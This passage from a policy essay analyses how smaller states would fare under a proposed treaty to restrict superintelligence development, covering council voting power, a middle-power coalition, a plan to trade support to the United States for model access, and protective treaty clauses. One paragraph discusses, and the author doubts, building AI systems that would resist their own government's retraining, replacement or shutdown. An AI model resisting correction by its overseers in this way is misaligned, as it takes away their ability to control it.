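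Smaller states would have some say in later decisions because every party could send a representative to the technical body's division that decides which research to restrict. Either council member could still veto its decisions. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, might have even less influence. Scher and colleagues suggest that, because of its disputed status, Taiwan could follow the rules and accept inspections without joining, as it does with nuclear safeguards.

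Other parties have little *recourse* if a council member breaks the rules. Any party may request a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, but the council must approve it by consensus. The United States could therefore block an inspection of its own laboratories. An inspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours, but it could veto individual inspectors and would face no more than 20 such visits a year. The technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China, but other parties would have no general right to see it.

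The council might also be able to disable chips remotely when it could not verify how a country was using them. The draft's dispute process could prevent some mistakes, but a government that fears an American kill switch would hardly be reassured if China shared control of it.

The agreement's durability would depend on continued cooperation between Washington and Beijing. Its obligations could also change without other parties' consent. The head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately for 30 days, and the council could then make the change permanent. The main benefit for smaller states is access to chips, but the agreement provides only a presumption that the technical body will approve sales between parties.

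*Freedom to leave* would be mostly formal. The draft sets a presumption against selling AI chips, or the machines that make them, to any state outside the treaty, and it reserves AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence for the parties. Scher and colleagues also discuss barring outsiders from renting chips or using models over the internet. They particularly worry about a country that joins, builds a chip industry and then withdraws. That worry is reasonable in a safety treaty, because an easy exit would let any member resume the race. But the council could use the same restrictions to keep a state inside an agreement that treated it badly.

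### A voting example

Smaller states could ask for votes on such a council, but a vote gives a state less influence than it seems to if the great powers need only one smaller state's support. Suppose a council has two great powers and three smaller states, and a measure needs three votes, including those of both great powers. The great powers could then pass a measure with any one smaller state's vote, even if the other two objected.

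A common way to compare voting power is to count how often a member is *decisive*, meaning that its vote alone would change the result. The calculation treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely.

1. *The smaller states vote separately.* The other four members can vote in 16 different ways. A is decisive only if both great powers vote yes while B and C vote no, which happens in one of the 16.

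2. *The smaller states vote as a bloc.* They hold an internal majority vote and then cast all three votes the same way. A decides the bloc's position when B and C disagree, which is half the time. The bloc decides the result when both great powers vote yes, which is a quarter of the time. A is therefore decisive in one of eight cases.

The table adds a bloc that votes yes only if all three of its members agree.

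| How the smaller states vote | Each smaller state is decisive | Each great power is decisive | Measures that pass | Measures that pass although A voted no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 1 in 16 | 7 in 16 | 7 in 32 | 3 in 32 |
| As a bloc, by majority | 1 in 8 | 1 in 4 | 4 in 32 | 1 in 32 |
| As a bloc, by unanimity | 1 in 16 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 32 | 0 |

A majority bloc doubles each smaller state's chance of being decisive and reduces the great powers' influence. It also makes bribery or pressure harder, because the great powers need to win over two of the three states instead of one. But A loses some control by joining. Outside the bloc, its vote is enough to pass anything that both great powers want, while inside it B and C can outvote A. This would matter if A urgently wanted a safety measure that its neighbours opposed.

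Unanimity protects A from any measure it dislikes but blocks almost everything. A council of five that decided by consensus, as the MIRI draft requires, would produce the same figures as a unanimous bloc. With only the two great powers on the council, one measure in four would pass instead of one in 32. Governments facing the same danger would agree more often than coin tosses do, but the example still shows why people who want a treaty to adapt quickly prefer a small council.

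### A coalition that starts without the home states

Another group of researchers has proposed that middle powers act before either home state does. Coalition members would accept checks on AI development much like those in the MIRI draft and press everyone else to accept them too. The researchers fear that most middle powers will otherwise have to ally with a superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty once it has superintelligence.

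To put pressure on outsiders, members would first restrict exports of AI hardware and software to them and limit imports of their AI services. If an outsider continued dangerous research, members would jointly impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. Each step would correspond to a published red line, so that the target knew what to expect and could not easily single out one member for retaliation. In extreme cases, members would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

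The agreement would take effect only once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. This threshold is a sensible answer to a problem in the bargaining models, where each state hesitates because it does not know whether the others will also refuse. No government would have to confront the United States until enough others had joined.

The population condition would be hard to meet. The 20 countries behind the Call for Control have only about 6% of the world's people, or roughly 9% if the rest of the EU is included. The coalition would need India or several other very populous countries. India did not sign the Call for Control, and The Tribune suggests that it prefers to keep its options open.

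The most serious objection came from a reader of the proposal, who pointed out that the United States could press members one at a time until some left. One author conceded the point and said there had not been time to address it in the first version. The author suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, but thought the coalition would ultimately depend on leaders who sincerely believed that superintelligence threatened their country's existence.

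Both parts of the reply have some merit. Suppose Washington offers a member a tariff exemption worth 5 if it leaves and threatens a loss of 4 if it stays. The member gains 9 by leaving, so the coalition needs a penalty greater than 9 to keep it. A penalty that large would also deter governments from joining, especially if they were unsure how the coalition would use it. A government's conviction would reduce the penalty needed, but it can change at the next election.

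If a member uses the import restrictions to block American AI services, its hospitals and companies lose access to the models, as they did in June 2026, but this time their own government is responsible. The coalition would therefore be easier to hold together if its members could offer each other an alternative, even a less capable one.

The same reader objected that American and Chinese leaders would accept enormous economic costs if they thought superintelligence was only two to five years away. The author agreed with this too, and said it was why the proposal included self-defence. But a military threat against a nuclear power might not be credible, and it could start the kind of war the agreement was supposed to prevent.

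### Helping the United States in return for guarantees

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies should prepare for advanced AI, has published almost the opposite plan. The plan assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence and that middle powers cannot catch up. It therefore recommends that democracies with influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, help the United States stay ahead of China and insist on access to frontier models in return. They should ask for the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces.

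The plan lists several ways to make that demand effective:

- Governments could host data centres for frontier developers in exchange for guaranteed access.

- They could invest heavily in the developers once the companies sell shares to the public, again in exchange for guarantees.

- Their businesses could use the models widely, so that cutting them off would cost the developers a lot of revenue.

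- They could build a relationship with China and, if the United States refused access, threaten to sell it chips and chipmaking equipment.

- Much later, they could demand the ability to disable or destroy American data centres if Washington broke the deal.

Most of these would give American developers more reason to keep their foreign customers, but they would not be enough if the American government insisted otherwise, as it did in June 2026.

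The threat to turn to China is meant to provide the missing outside option. The Forethought paper admits that such a threat is far outside what most governments would now consider. It would be especially hard for Japan, which needs American protection against China, and for any government that faced American demands to avoid rival AI groups. The threat is also useful mainly to countries that make something scarce. Chile or Kenya could promise to buy Chinese models, but neither makes lithography machines that it could withhold from the United States.

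In the plan's second stage, if the United States became dominant anyway, middle powers would demand that superintelligent systems be designed to refuse orders to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The author doubts this could work. To be binding, the restriction would have to survive every later attempt by the American government to retrain, replace or switch off the system. Washington would be giving a machine permanent control over part of its military power, and other governments would struggle to verify that it had done so. Middle powers would also have to secure the promise early, because their leverage would shrink as America's lead grew.

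A government mainly worried about losing access to AI has reason to help the United States, while one mainly worried that someone will build superintelligence has reason to join the coalition. Doing both would be difficult, because helping American developers move faster would undermine an agreement to stop them, and the coalition's trade restrictions would cut off the models that Forethought wants governments to secure.

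### Clauses that could protect the states represented

If the developers' home states negotiate a treaty, other governments may have to accept that the United States and China will write the first draft. Those governments could still ask for specific protections in return for joining. Each protection would make the agreement slower to reach, less secret, or both.

#### Consultation

The easiest protection to grant is a duty to consult. A treaty could require its council to send every party a proposed rule change, with reasons, 30 days before adopting it. Under the MIRI draft, an emergency change can take effect immediately but lapses after 30 days unless the council confirms it. The council could consult the parties during that period, so urgent measures would not have to wait.

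The loss of secrecy would be harder to avoid. A proposal to lower a training limit could reveal to more governments that someone has found a way to build a dangerous model with less computing power. Challenge inspections would need an exemption from advance notice, which could give a cheating developer time to move its chips. The council could inform the other parties afterwards.

#### A seat for a bloc

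Consultation does not help a state whose objections the council ignores. A shared seat with a vote would protect it better. In the coin-toss example, requiring one more bloc's approval would cut the share of measures that pass from one in four to one in eight.

The delay could be longer still, because the bloc's members would first have to agree on a mandate. They could limit the delay by voting only on changes to other states' obligations and leaving individual inspections to the two great powers. The members would also need a rule for choosing who occupies the seat, or the largest member could use the seat to protect its own developer.

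Every additional delegation also increases the risk of leaks. If the bloc's representative has to report sensitive inspection results to 27 governments, they will probably not stay secret for long. The bloc could restrict them to a small group of officials with security clearance, but most members would then have to trust a representative whose work they could not fully check.

#### Equal treatment and accession

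An equal-treatment clause would give all states in a similar position the same terms, including any later improvements. An accession clause would let a state join once it met published conditions, without the council's approval. Together, these clauses would prevent the great powers from setting easier entry terms for their friends than for other states.

Automatic accession could speed up the treaty's growth. But equal treatment would slow the first negotiations, because any concession made to attract India would also go to many states that would have joined without it. The great powers would resist such concessions for longer, and some reluctant states might stay out.

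Other parties could not enforce equal treatment if the council kept its bargains secret, so the clause would also require the council to publish them. Publication would be awkward for military data centres, which the MIRI draft allows inspectors to monitor less intrusively than other sites. The treaty could state the rules for each type of facility without revealing any facility's location, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that different rules may still look unfair.

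#### Consent to inspection

A host state could ask for the right to approve each visit, but this would slow challenge inspections. Three eight-chip servers are enough to exceed the MIRI draft's limit, and a determined owner could move them in an afternoon. A week's argument over consent would therefore make many inspections useless.

The host could instead consent when it joined and attach conditions. Its own officials could accompany the inspectors, and it could reject individuals it suspected of spying. The MIRI draft already includes a right to reject inspectors and a yearly limit on challenge inspections, but only the two great powers could approve monitored training runs. A regional inspectorate modelled on Euratom's could share that job. It would take time to create and would give one more organisation access to industrial secrets, though member states might trust it more than inspectors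 from Washington or Beijing.

#### Guaranteed access to compute

Access to compute would probably be the hardest protection for smaller states to obtain and the most valuable. A treaty could entitle every compliant party to a stated amount of computing power and to the models that the home states allow their own citizens to use. To suspend access, a home state would have to give notice and accept arbitration.

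A home state would reasonably object that it could not wait for arbitrators if a model turned out to be dangerous. The treaty could allow immediate suspension if it also applied to domestic users and was reviewed within 30 days. The American directive of June 2026 would not have met the first condition because it singled out foreign nationals. Suspending access for everyone would hurt the home state far more, so it would be less tempted to use suspension to pressure an ally. The review would force the home state to share some of its evidence, possibly including details that could help someone misuse the model.

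Even a written guarantee would give a smaller state little protection if the home state ignored it. The smaller state would be safer if some of the chips were on its territory and nobody could use the shutdown switch without its consent. In an emergency, however, the switch would be unusable until the slowest government had agreed.
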